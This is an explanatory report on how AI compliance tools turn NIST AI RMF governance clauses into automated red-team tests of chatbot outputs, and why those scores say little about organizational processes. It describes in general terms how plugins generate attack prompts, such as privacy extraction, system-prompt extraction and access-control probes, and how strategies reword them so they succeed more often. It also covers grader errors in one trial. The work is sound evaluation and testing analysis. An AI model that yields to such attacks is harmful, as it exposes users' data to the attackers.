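# When organizational governance requirements are converted into tests of AI model outputs

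## What do governance frameworks ask of organizations, and what does an output test measure?

A governance framework for artificial intelligence sets out what an organization should do when it builds, buys or runs AI systems. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written them. Much of their content is about what people do, such as who examines a system before its release, how often someone checks that the chosen measurements still make sense, and where a person harmed by an automated decision can complain. These clauses are process requirements. An organization meets them by taking action, such as holding a review, and no property of the model can substitute for that action.

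Output tests come from software testing. An output test automatically sends inputs to an AI system and grades the system's responses or actions. Some compliance tools include a mapping, a table that lists which output tests stand for each clause of a governance framework, so that a company can run the tests and present the results as evidence that it meets the clause. Whether the results are the right kind of evidence depends on the wording of the clause and on exactly what the test measured.

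### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023 (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*, main page). More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*, resource center page). Congress had called for such a resource in a 2020 law, but NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and meant for organizations of any size in any sector.

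The operative part is the Core. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) the agency sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles, training and the culture of the organization.
- Map covers context: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it may affect.
- Measure covers analysis, testing and monitoring of the risks found under Map.
- Manage covers decisions about those risks, including whether to deploy at all, and the response when something goes wrong.

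Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, the smallest numbered units. There are 72 subcategories in all, 22 of them under MEASURE. Most are a sentence long and describe a condition that should hold. MEASURE 2.1, for example, calls for documentation of test sets, metrics and testing tools.

NIST warns that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. Organizations may choose which subcategories to use. Anyone may still build a checklist from the Core, and a company with many AI systems will probably want one. But the checklist would be the work of whoever builds it, and completing it would not amount to a NIST verdict.

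Testing is still a large part of the framework. NIST wants organizations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation, and the 13 subcategories of MEASURE 2 deal with evaluating the system itself. Under MEASURE 2.5 the organization demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and under MEASURE 2.6 that it is safe. Other subcategories call for evaluations of security, privacy risk and bias. An output test can supply direct evidence for parts of these subcategories. The nine subcategories in MEASURE 1, 3 and 4, including 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3, mostly concern how people choose metrics, who takes part in the measurement, how they track risks over time and whom they consult.

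### Three clauses, piece by piece

Most of NIST's subcategories don't specify who in the organization should act. GOVERN 2.3 is an exception, since it makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. In the three clauses here, processes "are established" and assessors "are involved", but no one is named to do either. The organization has to decide who is responsible, and under GOVERN 2.1 it documents those roles and lines of communication. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of voluntary suggestions. *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, gives a better idea of what the short clauses look like in practice.

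Under **MEASURE 1.2**, the suitability of an organization's AI metrics and the effectiveness of its controls are "regularly assessed and updated", and this work also covers error reports and possible effects on the communities concerned. A metric here is a number by which the organization judges its system, such as an error rate. A control is a safeguard, such as a content filter or a human check on certain decisions. The organization therefore has to check whether each metric still measures what matters in the present use and whether each safeguard still works. Because the text says "updated", the organization also has to be able to change the metrics after reassessing them.

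According to the Playbook, a good metric can stop being adequate when the setting of use changes or when incoming data drift away from the data on which the developers built the system. Suppose a clinic tested its symptom chatbot on questions in English and then opened it to Spanish speakers. The old accuracy figure can stay at 95 percent for years while it describes a shrinking share of the patients. NIST suggests checking whether measurements taken in one context apply in another, and developing new metrics when the existing ones are inadequate. The wording of the clause is also unclear about whether organizations should update error reports or learn from them. The Playbook resolves this by suggesting that organizations record the reports and use them to judge whether the metrics suffice.

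The people who own the evaluation and have authority to change it are therefore the ones who carry out MEASURE 1.2. It sets no interval for "regularly", and GOVERN 1.5 leaves the frequency of periodic review to the organization. The evidence of this work would be a series of dated reviews, the justification for each metric, the error reports that the reviewers considered, and either a list of metrics that differs from last year's or a stated reason why it is unchanged.

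NIST's **MEASURE 1.3** calls for regular assessments and updates to involve internal experts who "did not serve as front-line developers for the system", independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore meet this part of the clause using only employees from another team. The clause also calls for consultation with domain experts, users, AI actors outside the team and affected communities, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organization largely decides how much consultation is necessary.

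Elsewhere in the Core, NIST gives the reason for the clause, saying that independent review can make testing more effective and can mitigate internal biases and conflicts of interest. In the Playbook, NIST suggests assessing the "independence and stature" of the people who test and oversee the system, whether they have the resources to do the work, and whether the testing arrangements give anyone an incentive to find problems. It also recommends separate testing teams that can make their own decisions and force a change of course. These are all facts about the relations between people, such as who appointed the assessor, who sets the budget, and who can overrule a finding.

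The assessors examine the system and the measurements its developers have made of it. Their review produces a record of their names and positions, the authority delegated to them, the scope of their work, their findings, and the developers' responses. An organization chart from the time of the review would help a later reader judge the assessors' independence, since a reviewer who reported to the product manager was not very independent, whatever their title.

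MEASURE 3.3 requires organizations to establish feedback processes through which end users and impacted communities can "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and to integrate these processes into their evaluation metrics. Members of impacted communities may never use the system themselves, such as a rental applicant whom a landlord's screening software rejects. A report gives the organization information, but an appeal needs a person who can review an individual decision and reverse it. MANAGE 4.1 lists "appeal and override" together as mechanisms that should operate after deployment.

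The last element of MEASURE 3.3 is the easiest to overlook. A complaints desk that settles every case fairly still falls short if none of its findings reach the people who measure the system. Under GOVERN 5.2, the development team should also be able to build adjudicated feedback, meaning feedback that somebody has weighed and decided on, into the design. The duty therefore falls on at least two groups. The staff who handle complaints leave a log of dates, decisions and reasons, and the staff who maintain the metrics leave changes that a reader can trace to particular complaints.

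### The revision under way

As of early December 2026, the 2023 version of the NIST AI RMF was still current. NIST says on its website that a revision is in progress, and it plans to update the Playbook afterwards. Some of the changes come from the White House, which, NIST reports, told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

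None of those terms appears in MEASURE 1.2, 1.3 or 3.3. The deletions seem more likely to affect GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, although the Playbook's advice on MEASURE 1.3 includes evaluating a "demographically diverse internal team". NIST may make changes beyond those in the Action Plan.

NIST has been adding profiles, documents that apply the framework to a particular technology or setting. It released one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. The framework has kept its name even though President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. NIST modified its topic page, now headed *Super intelligence* (2017), a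 day after the order, and the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under that title.

### The same duties in ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organization runs its AI work. An outside body can certify that an organization meets the standard. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, with auditors chosen so that the audit is objective and impartial. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the system at planned intervals, considering the results of audits and monitoring and any past failures to meet requirements. The controls listed in an annex include a way for outside parties to report adverse impacts.

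The match with the NIST clauses is close, but what is assessed differs. An internal auditor under clause 9.2 examines the management system and might find it in order without prompting the AI system. The assessor in MEASURE 1.3 helps assess the AI system itself.

The European Union's AI Act makes similar duties legally binding. Article 17, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a documented quality management system. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name; high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The article lists 13 elements, including procedures for examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, and how often these must happen, which resembles MEASURE 1.2. Other elements include monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents, communication with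 authorities, customers and other interested parties, and an accountability framework for management and staff.

Article 17 has no direct counterpart to the independent assessor of MEASURE 1.3, although elsewhere the Act requires an outside "notified body" to examine the quality management system for some systems before sale. The article also doesn't include a right to appeal an outcome. It covers communicating with customers, but that is a weaker duty than reconsidering a decision about them.

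Providers do not have to comply with Article 17 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products. The law firm Cuatrecasas specifies in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the first date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, and Article 17 is in section 3.

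### An output test from prompt to pass rate

In a hypothetical example, a city housing authority runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions and can look up their accounts. The authority uses a testing tool to find out whether the chatbot reveals one tenant's debts to another person.

The tool's privacy plugin, a module that generates prompts for one kind of failure, writes 200 messages in which someone posing as a relative, a lawyer or a repair contractor asks what a named tenant owes. The tool sends the messages to the chatbot one at a time and stores the replies. A grader then fails any reply that discloses a detail of the tenant's account. The grader can be a fixed rule, such as a search for account numbers, or a second language model with written instructions. Suppose 188 replies pass, a rate of 94 percent. If the authority had set the threshold at 90 percent, the tool reports a pass.

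In symbols, let x₁ to xₙ be the prompts, let yᵢ be the system's reply to prompt xᵢ, and let the grader g return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Then

pass rate = (1/n) × [g(x₁, y₁) + g(x₂, y₂) + … + g(xₙ, yₙ)].

Every term in the formula limits what the result means. The prompts are a sample of what the plugin tends to write, and even if they are treated as independent draws, 200 of them give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 90 to 97 percent. The sample doesn't cover a neighbor with a cleverer story. The replies come from one version of the model with one set of instructions, and they may change when the supplier updates it. The grader can also make mistakes. If it misses a quarter of the real disclosures and never fails a harmless reply, 12 recorded failures would mean about 16 actual ones.

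So the test estimates how often this configuration, given prompts like these, produces replies that this grader accepts. It can also reveal problems that a review of the authority's privacy policy would miss. Here it found 12 disclosures in 200 attempts, which should worry the authority even though the tool reported a pass.

Suppose the authority wants evidence for MEASURE 3.3 and uses the tool to send the chatbot 200 differently worded questions about how to appeal a decision. The chatbot gives the correct email address every time and scores 100 percent. The score would be the same whether officers answered each appeal within a week or never opened the mailbox.

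### Structure, process and outcome

People assessing medical care faced a similar problem decades earlier. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished three things an assessor might examine. Structure is the setting of care, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how a hospital is organized. Process is what doctors and nurses do for patients. Outcome is what happens to the patients' health.

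Donabedian thought that outcomes were not always the best guide to the quality of care. Patients sometimes recover under poor care or die under excellent care, because many other things affect the result. In a later article, *The Quality of Care* (1988), Donabedian added that good structure makes good process more likely, and good process makes good outcomes more likely, but an assessor has to establish such a link before using any of the three to judge quality.

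At the housing authority, the appeals office and its written procedure are structure, an officer reading and deciding an appeal is process, and whether a tenant with a wrong bill gets it corrected is the outcome. The chatbot's replies are harder to classify. To the tenant, they are part of the service. For a clause such as MEASURE 1.3, they are outcomes that a good review should improve, so Donabedian's caution about outcomes applies. The chatbot may protect tenants' accounts well because the company that trained the underlying model taught it to, even if the authority never conducted a review. Or the authority may have conducted a thorough review last month but not yet released the fixes. Inferring anything about the review from the pass rate therefore requires evidence that the two are correlated.

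Psychologists and other social scientists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. NIST's MAP 2.3 lists "construct validation" among the matters that an organization should identify and document. The privacy test has a fair amount of construct validity as a measure of disclosure by the chatbot, but anyone using it to measure independent review would need a separate argument that it is valid for that purpose at all.

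False assurance is confidence, unjustified by the evidence, that a requirement is met or a risk is controlled. It can arise even when every figure in a test report is correct, if a manager or regulator takes the figures as evidence of something the test did not measure.

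## How does a compliance tool turn a clause into a test?

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing applications built on language models. OpenAI has bought the company that makes it. The tool automates red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, ranging from insults to database attacks. Users can pick plugins one by one or choose a preset, a bundle that Promptfoo's maker has arranged under the headings of a governance framework.

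Promptfoo's preset for the NIST AI RMF covers only the MEASURE function. The company's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists which plugins correspond to which subcategory, so anyone can trace a clause to a verdict.

### From clause number to verdict

Suppose the housing authority with the tenants' chatbot wants evidence for MEASURE 1.2, under which an organization regularly reassesses its metrics and safeguards. An employee types the label `nist:ai:measure:1.2` into Promptfoo's configuration file. The tool looks up the label and replaces it with two plugins, one for "excessive agency" and one for misinformation.

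The plugins then write the prompts. According to Promptfoo's *Excessive Agency Plugin*, that plugin's prompts request actions that a text-based model can't perform, such as making a phone call, saving a file to outside storage or handling a physical object. A prompt for the housing authority might ask the chatbot to call a plumber. The misinformation plugin's prompts are designed to get the chatbot to spread false or misleading claims. Both plugins base their prompts on a "purpose", the employee's description of the application.

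Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* specifies that each plugin generates five prompts by default, so the test of MEASURE 1.2 starts with ten. The user can also add strategies, which reword the prompts or spread an attack over several messages so that the attack is more likely to succeed.

According to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*, the grader is a language model, GPT-5 by default, that compares each reply with the stated purpose and the plugin's criteria. The criteria for excessive agency are whether the system claims to have done something impossible, whether it asks for clarification when it should, and whether it uses only the software tools it needs and is allowed to use. A reply saying that the chatbot has called the plumber fails, while one saying that it can't make calls and giving the number of the repairs office passes.

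The lookup table turns the clause number, MEASURE 1.2, into two plugins. After that, the run is the same as if someone had chosen those plugins for an unrelated reason. Promptfoo does not list the clause's text among the things that guide the grader, so any connection between the result and the clause has to lie in the table.

Users can strongly influence the verdict. They write the application's purpose, can add grading instructions that override the default criteria where the two conflict, and can manually change a pass to a fail or the reverse. There are sensible reasons for these controls. For example, an appointment assistant with a working calendar should be able to book appointments, but a grader without information about the calendar will fail it for saying that it has booked one. Promptfoo recommends adding context about the application as the best way to reduce such mistakes. However,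 users' influence makes a pass rate hard to interpret without the configuration file. One setting can also assign the same model to write the attacks and grade the replies, so both steps may miss the same problems.

A small trial suggests how much the grader matters. In NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), the security consultant Tanguy Snoeck built a deliberately vulnerable chatbot and ran three of Promptfoo's access-control plugins against it. The chatbot's code never checked whether a user had permission to open a document or send an email, and relied on the language model to refuse. Promptfoo reported that 93.33 percent of the tests passed. Snoeck then read the replies and found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66 percent.

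Those percentages fit a run of 15 prompts, five for each plugin, in which the grader caught one of two failures. When Snoeck added a strategy, the corrected pass rate fell to 73.3 percent, though the chatbot had the same hole in its code throughout. The tests did find the hole, but the score depended heavily on how aggressively the tool tested the chatbot and on whether a person checked the grades.

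### The mapping in full

The complete preset, as Promptfoo documents it, looks like this:

| MEASURE subcategories | Plugins |
|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.2, 2.4, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 | Excessive agency; misinformation |
| 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 2.13 | Excessive agency |
| 2.1, 2.2, 2.10 | Privacy violations; four plugins for leaks of personal data |
| 2.6 | Chemical and biological weapons; indiscriminate weapons; unsafe practices |
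| 2.7 | Cybercrime; two plugins for injecting commands into computers and databases |
| 2.8 | Three access-control plugins |
| 2.11 | Harassment and bullying; hate speech; insults |
| 2.12 | None |
| 1.3 | Absent from the list |

Of the 20 subcategories that have a test, 13 are tested with excessive-agency prompts. Nine of those are also tested for misinformation, and the other four have no other test. MEASURE 1.2 and MEASURE 3.3 get identical tests, although MEASURE 1.2 is about reassessing metrics and MEASURE 3.3 is about complaints and appeals from the people affected.

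Promptfoo removes duplicate plugins before a run, so the whole preset comes down to 19 plugins and, with the default settings, 95 prompts before any strategies add more. Five of those prompts, about phone calls and similar actions, supply some or all of the evidence for 13 subcategories. If the model falsely claims to have phoned a plumber, that one failure counts against all 13. The table contains only seven different combinations of plugins, so the 20 results can reflect at most seven different tests.

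How well the plugins fit the requirements varies a lot. MEASURE 2.10 covers the system's privacy risk, and attempts to extract personal data are direct evidence of that. The security plugins under MEASURE 2.7 are also a reasonable start. MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias, but the preset checks whether the system can be provoked into hate speech, harassment or insults, and a system that produces none of these can still treat people unequally. Promptfoo has separate plugins for bias by age, disability, gender and race, but the documented preset doesn't use them for MEASURE 2.11.

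The strangest match may be MEASURE 2.1, the clause about documenting test sets, metrics and tools. The preset covers it with attempts to extract personal data, under the heading "Test for privacy in evaluation contexts". A company that ran the preset and kept the configuration file and results would have some of the documentation the clause calls for, whether the chatbot passed or failed.

Promptfoo's summary of the framework omits MEASURE 1.3, on independent assessors, and the company gives no reason. It does explain the gap at MEASURE 2.12, by saying that assessing environmental impact would require monitoring the computing infrastructure. Yet it describes the full preset as testing a system against "all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria".

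### Changes in the wording

Promptfoo's summary also departs from the original text of several clauses. Four of the differences affect what an organization would have to do:

| Subcategory | What the original calls for | What the paraphrase calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Monitoring how the system and its components function and behave in production | Regular evaluation for safety risks |
| 2.8 | Examining risks to do with transparency and accountability | Evaluating privacy and data protection practices |
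| 2.13 | Evaluating whether the organization's own metrics and testing processes are effective | Assessing transparency methods and tools |
| 4.1 | Connecting measurement to the setting of use, with input from domain experts and end users | Processes through which users and stakeholders report problems |

The original MEASURE 2.4 requires records from a live system over a period of time, which a batch of prompts sent before release can't supply. The paraphrase is closer to the opening of MEASURE 2.6. Because the paraphrase is about evaluating safety risks, sending prompts looks like the obvious way to meet it.

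Something similar happens with MEASURE 2.8. NIST asks about transparency and accountability, which includes who answers for a system's mistakes. Promptfoo's version is about privacy, which is easy to turn into a test of whether a chatbot will show users records they have no right to see. The three plugins for this clause are the ones used in Snoeck's trial, where they exposed a serious flaw. The tests are useful, but they have little to do with NIST's clause.

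The change to MEASURE 2.13 loses the most. The original requires an organization to examine whether its own tests work. Snoeck did a small part of this by rereading the grader's decisions. The paraphrase makes the clause about transparency, so the preset can cover it with excessive-agency prompts, presumably because a system should be open about what it can do, though Promptfoo doesn't spell this out. A company could pass this version of the clause with a grader that misses half the failures, and those misses would make a pass more likely.

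Altered wording explains some of the mapping, but not MEASURE 4.1's. Promptfoo's paraphrase of that clause repeats its paraphrase of MEASURE 3.3 word for word. It describes a channel for reporting problems, which an organization still has to set up, so the new wording makes the clause no easier to test. The preset assigns it the usual two plugins anyway.

The paraphrase of MEASURE 3.3 also drops the right to appeal. The paraphrase of MEASURE 1.1 leaves out NIST's statement that organizations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. A company might have recorded there that prompts can't test for a complaints process. Promptfoo advises users to meet the "regularly assessed" requirements with continuous testing. Nightly tests can show that a content filter still works, which covers part of MEASURE 1.2, but running the same metric every night won't show whether it is the right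 one.

### Detoxio's pass marks

Detoxio, another vendor, publishes a very similar table in *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, a guide for security leaders and "non-technical stakeholders". The same 20 subcategories have tests, MEASURE 2.12 has "no plugins", and MEASURE 1.3 has no row. The same 13 rely on tests for excessive agency, but only five of them also have tests for misinformation, and MEASURE 3.3 is tested only for excessive agency. Two teams are unlikely to have independently chosen leaks of personal data as the test for documenting test sets, so either one table derives from the other or both have a common source. Detoxio counts 23 "Measures" in the framework, but the MEASURE function has 22 subcategories and Detoxio's table has 21 rows.

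The guide also includes part of a sample report, which gives the NIST AI RMF an "Overall Risk" of 78 percent. Of the clauses listed, Measure 1.1 passes and Measures 2.1 and 2.4 fail. Detoxio says each clause passes or fails based on the outcomes of its plugins, but doesn't explain how it calculates the percentage.

Detoxio's table gives MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.4 exactly the same two plugins, yet the sample shows the first passing and the second failing. That could hardly happen if both results came from one set of prompts. The sample may be only a mock-up, or the tool may write new prompts for each clause, in which case chance could produce the difference. Either way, the tests don't show that the organization chooses its metrics well (the subject of MEASURE 1.1) or monitors its system badly (the subject of MEASURE 2.4), though a reader would naturally interpret the results that way.

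Detoxio says its reports list plugin names next to the results, so a reader who knows what the excessive-agency plugin does could work this out. But the guide promises "no coding required", and many of its readers will probably look only at the PASS and FAIL marks.

### How other tools draw the line

DeepTeam, an open-source tool from the company Confident AI, also has a NIST preset. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* describes the preset as automatically mapping the NIST framework's categories "to the right vulnerabilities and attacks". A language model grades the outputs, and the tool reports a pass rate for each vulnerability.

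On Confident AI's paid platform, the NIST preset is a template that customers can edit. The company's *Red Teaming Frameworks & Policies* explains that they can add or remove whole risk categories, and that the tool tests every vulnerability in a category with every attack in it. A category with four vulnerabilities and three attacks produces 12 test cases. NIST lets organizations choose which subcategories to use, so editing the template is consistent with its framework. But two companies can each report a result for "NIST AI RMF" from tests that have almost nothing in common, so a customer comparing them would need the list of tests behind each result.

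Dreadnode, which also sells red-teaming software, reports a percentage that it calls coverage. According to Dreadnode's *Compliance*, this is the share of a framework's categories that the red team tested, though the word could suggest the share of requirements that the organization meets. A system could have full coverage even if every attack on it succeeded. Dreadnode acknowledges this openly and tells customers to look at both coverage and the attacks' success rates before deciding whether to deploy.

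The NIST part of Dreadnode's mapping lists only the four functions, without subcategories, and Dreadnode assigns tags to each type of attack in advance. An attempt to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, for example, gets the tag MEASURE. If the four functions are the categories that Dreadnode counts, a single attack of this kind would bring NIST coverage to 25 percent. The tag is accurate, since the attack measures something about the system, but it doesn't specify which of the 22 clauses under MEASURE the attack is evidence for.

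ConstantX, a service that tests AI agents before deployment, is more careful about its limits. Its *NIST AI RMF (AI 100-1)* excludes the whole GOVERN function because it concerns policies, roles and accountability. It also excludes ten subcategories of MEASURE and gives a reason for each. It excludes MEASURE 1.2 and 3.3 because they are "organizational process activity", MEASURE 2.4 because testing before deployment isn't monitoring in production, and MEASURE 2.8 because transparency and accountability are matters of governance.

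ConstantX quotes NIST's wording, sometimes shortened, beside each of its claims. It declined to claim several clauses for which Promptfoo offers tests, including 2.4, 2.8 and 2.9. This is some evidence that the paraphrases matter.

Even so, ConstantX says it satisfies 12 subcategories, and a few of these claims look doubtful. MEASURE 4.3 concerns changes in performance that the organization identifies through field data and consultations, including with affected communities. As evidence, ConstantX compares two models' test scores, 100 percent for Opus 4.5 and 85.85 percent for GPT 5.4. The comparison measures a difference in performance, but it didn't involve consulting affected communities. For MEASURE 1.3, the company relies on its own position as an outside evaluator. This is at least the right kind of evidence, since it concerns who did the assessment and doesn't depend on the model's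 replies.

ai-blackteam, a small tool, is at the other extreme and scores the GOVERN function itself. It defines the function as "policies, processes, and accountability" but rates it by how often a model blocks attempts to extract personal data, reveal its instructions or evade regulations, among other things. In the sample output, the model blocks 165 of 174 attempts, and GOVERN receives a PASS at 94.8 percent. A company with no AI policy could get the same score by buying access to the same model. The tool averages such results with those for the EU AI Act into a single compliance score, 91.2 percent in the example, and suggests that users put the file in their audit package.

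### Why companies want the mappings

Not all vendors claim that passing a scan amounts to compliance. In the limitations section of its NIST preset documentation, Promptfoo says that MEASURE 3.3 needs "organizational procedures" and that MEASURE 4.3 needs business context beyond automated testing. The company recommends combining scans with manual review and user feedback, and working on all four functions of the framework. It describes scanning as one part of a program that also includes governance, documentation and work with stakeholders. HackerOne, a security company, has a similar mapping, and its *Advancing AI Red Teaming* states that the mapping is not a regulatory certification and "does not guarantee compliance".

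These warnings are fair and help readers understand the tools. They would be more effective if the preset that comes with a warning about MEASURE 3.3 didn't also contain a test for it. Promptfoo is also less cautious in its marketing. On its product page *Complete AI model security*, it invites customers to "ensure compliance" with the NIST framework's requirements.

Presets are in demand partly because they save work. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a tester has to run many prompts repeatedly, which NVISO calls cumbersome to do by hand. A preset takes minutes to configure. It also spares a small company from reading 22 clauses and deciding what evidence each one needs, although that decision is where the mappings are most often wrong.

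Software teams also want checks that they can repeat. Confident AI advertises red teaming on every new release or on a regular schedule, with alerts when new weaknesses appear. An automated test can run every time a developer changes a line of a product's instructions, which is more often than a committee could review it. The procedure stays more consistent between runs than the prompts, because a model may write new ones each time. Promptfoo offers a strategy that reruns earlier failed tests, which helps a team check that a fix still works.

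Buyers also ask suppliers for proof. TrustAtlas, a site that profiles vendors, has a list of suggested questions for buyers under the MEASURE function, such as requests for the latest security audit report and a summary of outside penetration tests. A supplier that gets many such questionnaires will want a document with the framework's name on it. HackerOne says that regulators and governance boards now expect companies to show how technical findings relate to requirements. As evidence, it cited the August 2026 date for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which legislators have since postponed.

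Promptfoo makes such documents easy to produce. Its report includes every framework the tool supports unless the user filters the list, so a team that ran a scan only to find security holes also receives results under headings for NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and European data protection law.

ConstantX makes a more substantial argument, that most governance platforms meet the NIST framework with questionnaires, risk scorecards and policy documents, none of which can show how a system performs under conditions like those of its actual use. It says a statement that someone reviewed the model and judged the risk to be medium "is not a measurement". This is a good objection for clauses such as MEASURE 2.3 and 2.6, since an organization could complete all these documents without finding out that its chatbot discloses tenants' debts.

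## What can a score on model outputs show about an institution?

Psychologists often want to measure attributes they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or skill at planning, so they try to infer them from questionnaire scores. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before they publish such a test. Its main innovation was the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defined a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to show up in test performance.

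In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone can use that correlation to predict sweating without saying what the test measures. But if someone says that it measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that the scores agree with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are. The scores also have almost no relation to the students' career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

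Likewise, in the housing authority's privacy test, the claim that the chatbot protects tenants' privacy needs more justification than the claim that 188 of 200 replies passed.

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Shepard (2016) similarly wrote that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses. Messick also allowed that scores can describe institutions, giving school dropout rates as an example, so an institution can in principle be measured with a number. But a dropout rate measures what happens to a school's own students, and a researcher would still have to separate the school's influence from other influences, such as the local job market.

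Messick named two main threats to validity, and a test can have both. In "construct underrepresentation", the test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. In "construct-irrelevant variance", something else affects the scores, as when slow readers lose marks on a history exam.

### How AI researchers use the idea

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach helped bring this vocabulary into computer science with work on measurement and fairness, first circulated in 2019 and published in 2021. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites them among its predecessors and focuses on the claims people make from test results. A model that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. An evaluator would need much more evidence to show that the model reasons about mathematics as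 well as a human expert, because that claim is further from what the test measured.

Many evaluators don't provide that evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers for keywords and screened the results with a language model. Then 29 experts chose 445 papers and answered a standard list of questions about each.

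Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Definitions of "harmlessness" are a typical example. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The papers had also passed peer review and had several pages for defending their choices, which is usually much more room than a compliance plugin's documentation has.

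NIST has begun to address the problem. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the blog of the agency's AI testing center, Keller, Steed and Bergman acknowledge that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". In January 2026 the center released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the center asks evaluators in the draft to state the construct they want to measure and whether a benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy.

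A vendor could add this information to a mapping in one line per clause. For MEASURE 3.3, the vendor would write that the construct is a working process for complaints and appeals, and that the prompts are at best a proxy. A customer would then know to ask how the prompts relate to that process.

NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies that build, buy or evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks for organizations short of time, expertise or money but warns that these tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft also has a table separating the objectives that suit automated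 benchmarks from those that need other methods. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026, and does not appear to have published a final version as of early December.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, has also published guidance on automated evaluations, but the document excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). It therefore gives evaluators no guidance on whether a score supports a statement about a company.

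### Five kinds of validity and one claim

Passing Promptfoo's NIST preset would not support a company's claim to a customer that it meets MEASURE 3.3, the clause on complaints and appeals. For that clause, the preset uses only misinformation prompts and requests for things the model cannot do, such as phoning a plumber.

Content validity depends on whether the test items are a fair sample of the subject. Cronbach and Meehl describe establishing it by defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. For MEASURE 3.3, the universe would include complaints, decisions on appeals, how long each took, and subsequent changes to the metrics. None of the scan's prompts comes from that universe, so the scan is an extreme case of construct underrepresentation. Even asking the chatbot how to appeal would test only whether people can find out about the process.

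Convergent validity requires a measure to agree with other measures of the same thing. For MEASURE 3.3, the other measures might be an inspection of the appeals log and a survey of tenants who had complained. If the scan worked, authorities that score high on it should also do well in the inspection and the survey.

A buyer can't assume that two tests labeled "safety" are interchangeable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning mostly did, but correlations among those sharing the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so weak correlations don't prove that any of the tests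 were badly built.

Discriminant validity requires that measures of different things be able to give different results. Promptfoo's mapping fails this requirement by design because it uses the same two plugins for MEASURE 3.3 and eight other clauses, including MEASURE 1.2. If a company handles appeals very well but hasn't reviewed its metrics in five years, a single run of those plugins can't give it a high score for appeals (MEASURE 3.3) and a low one for metric review (MEASURE 1.2).

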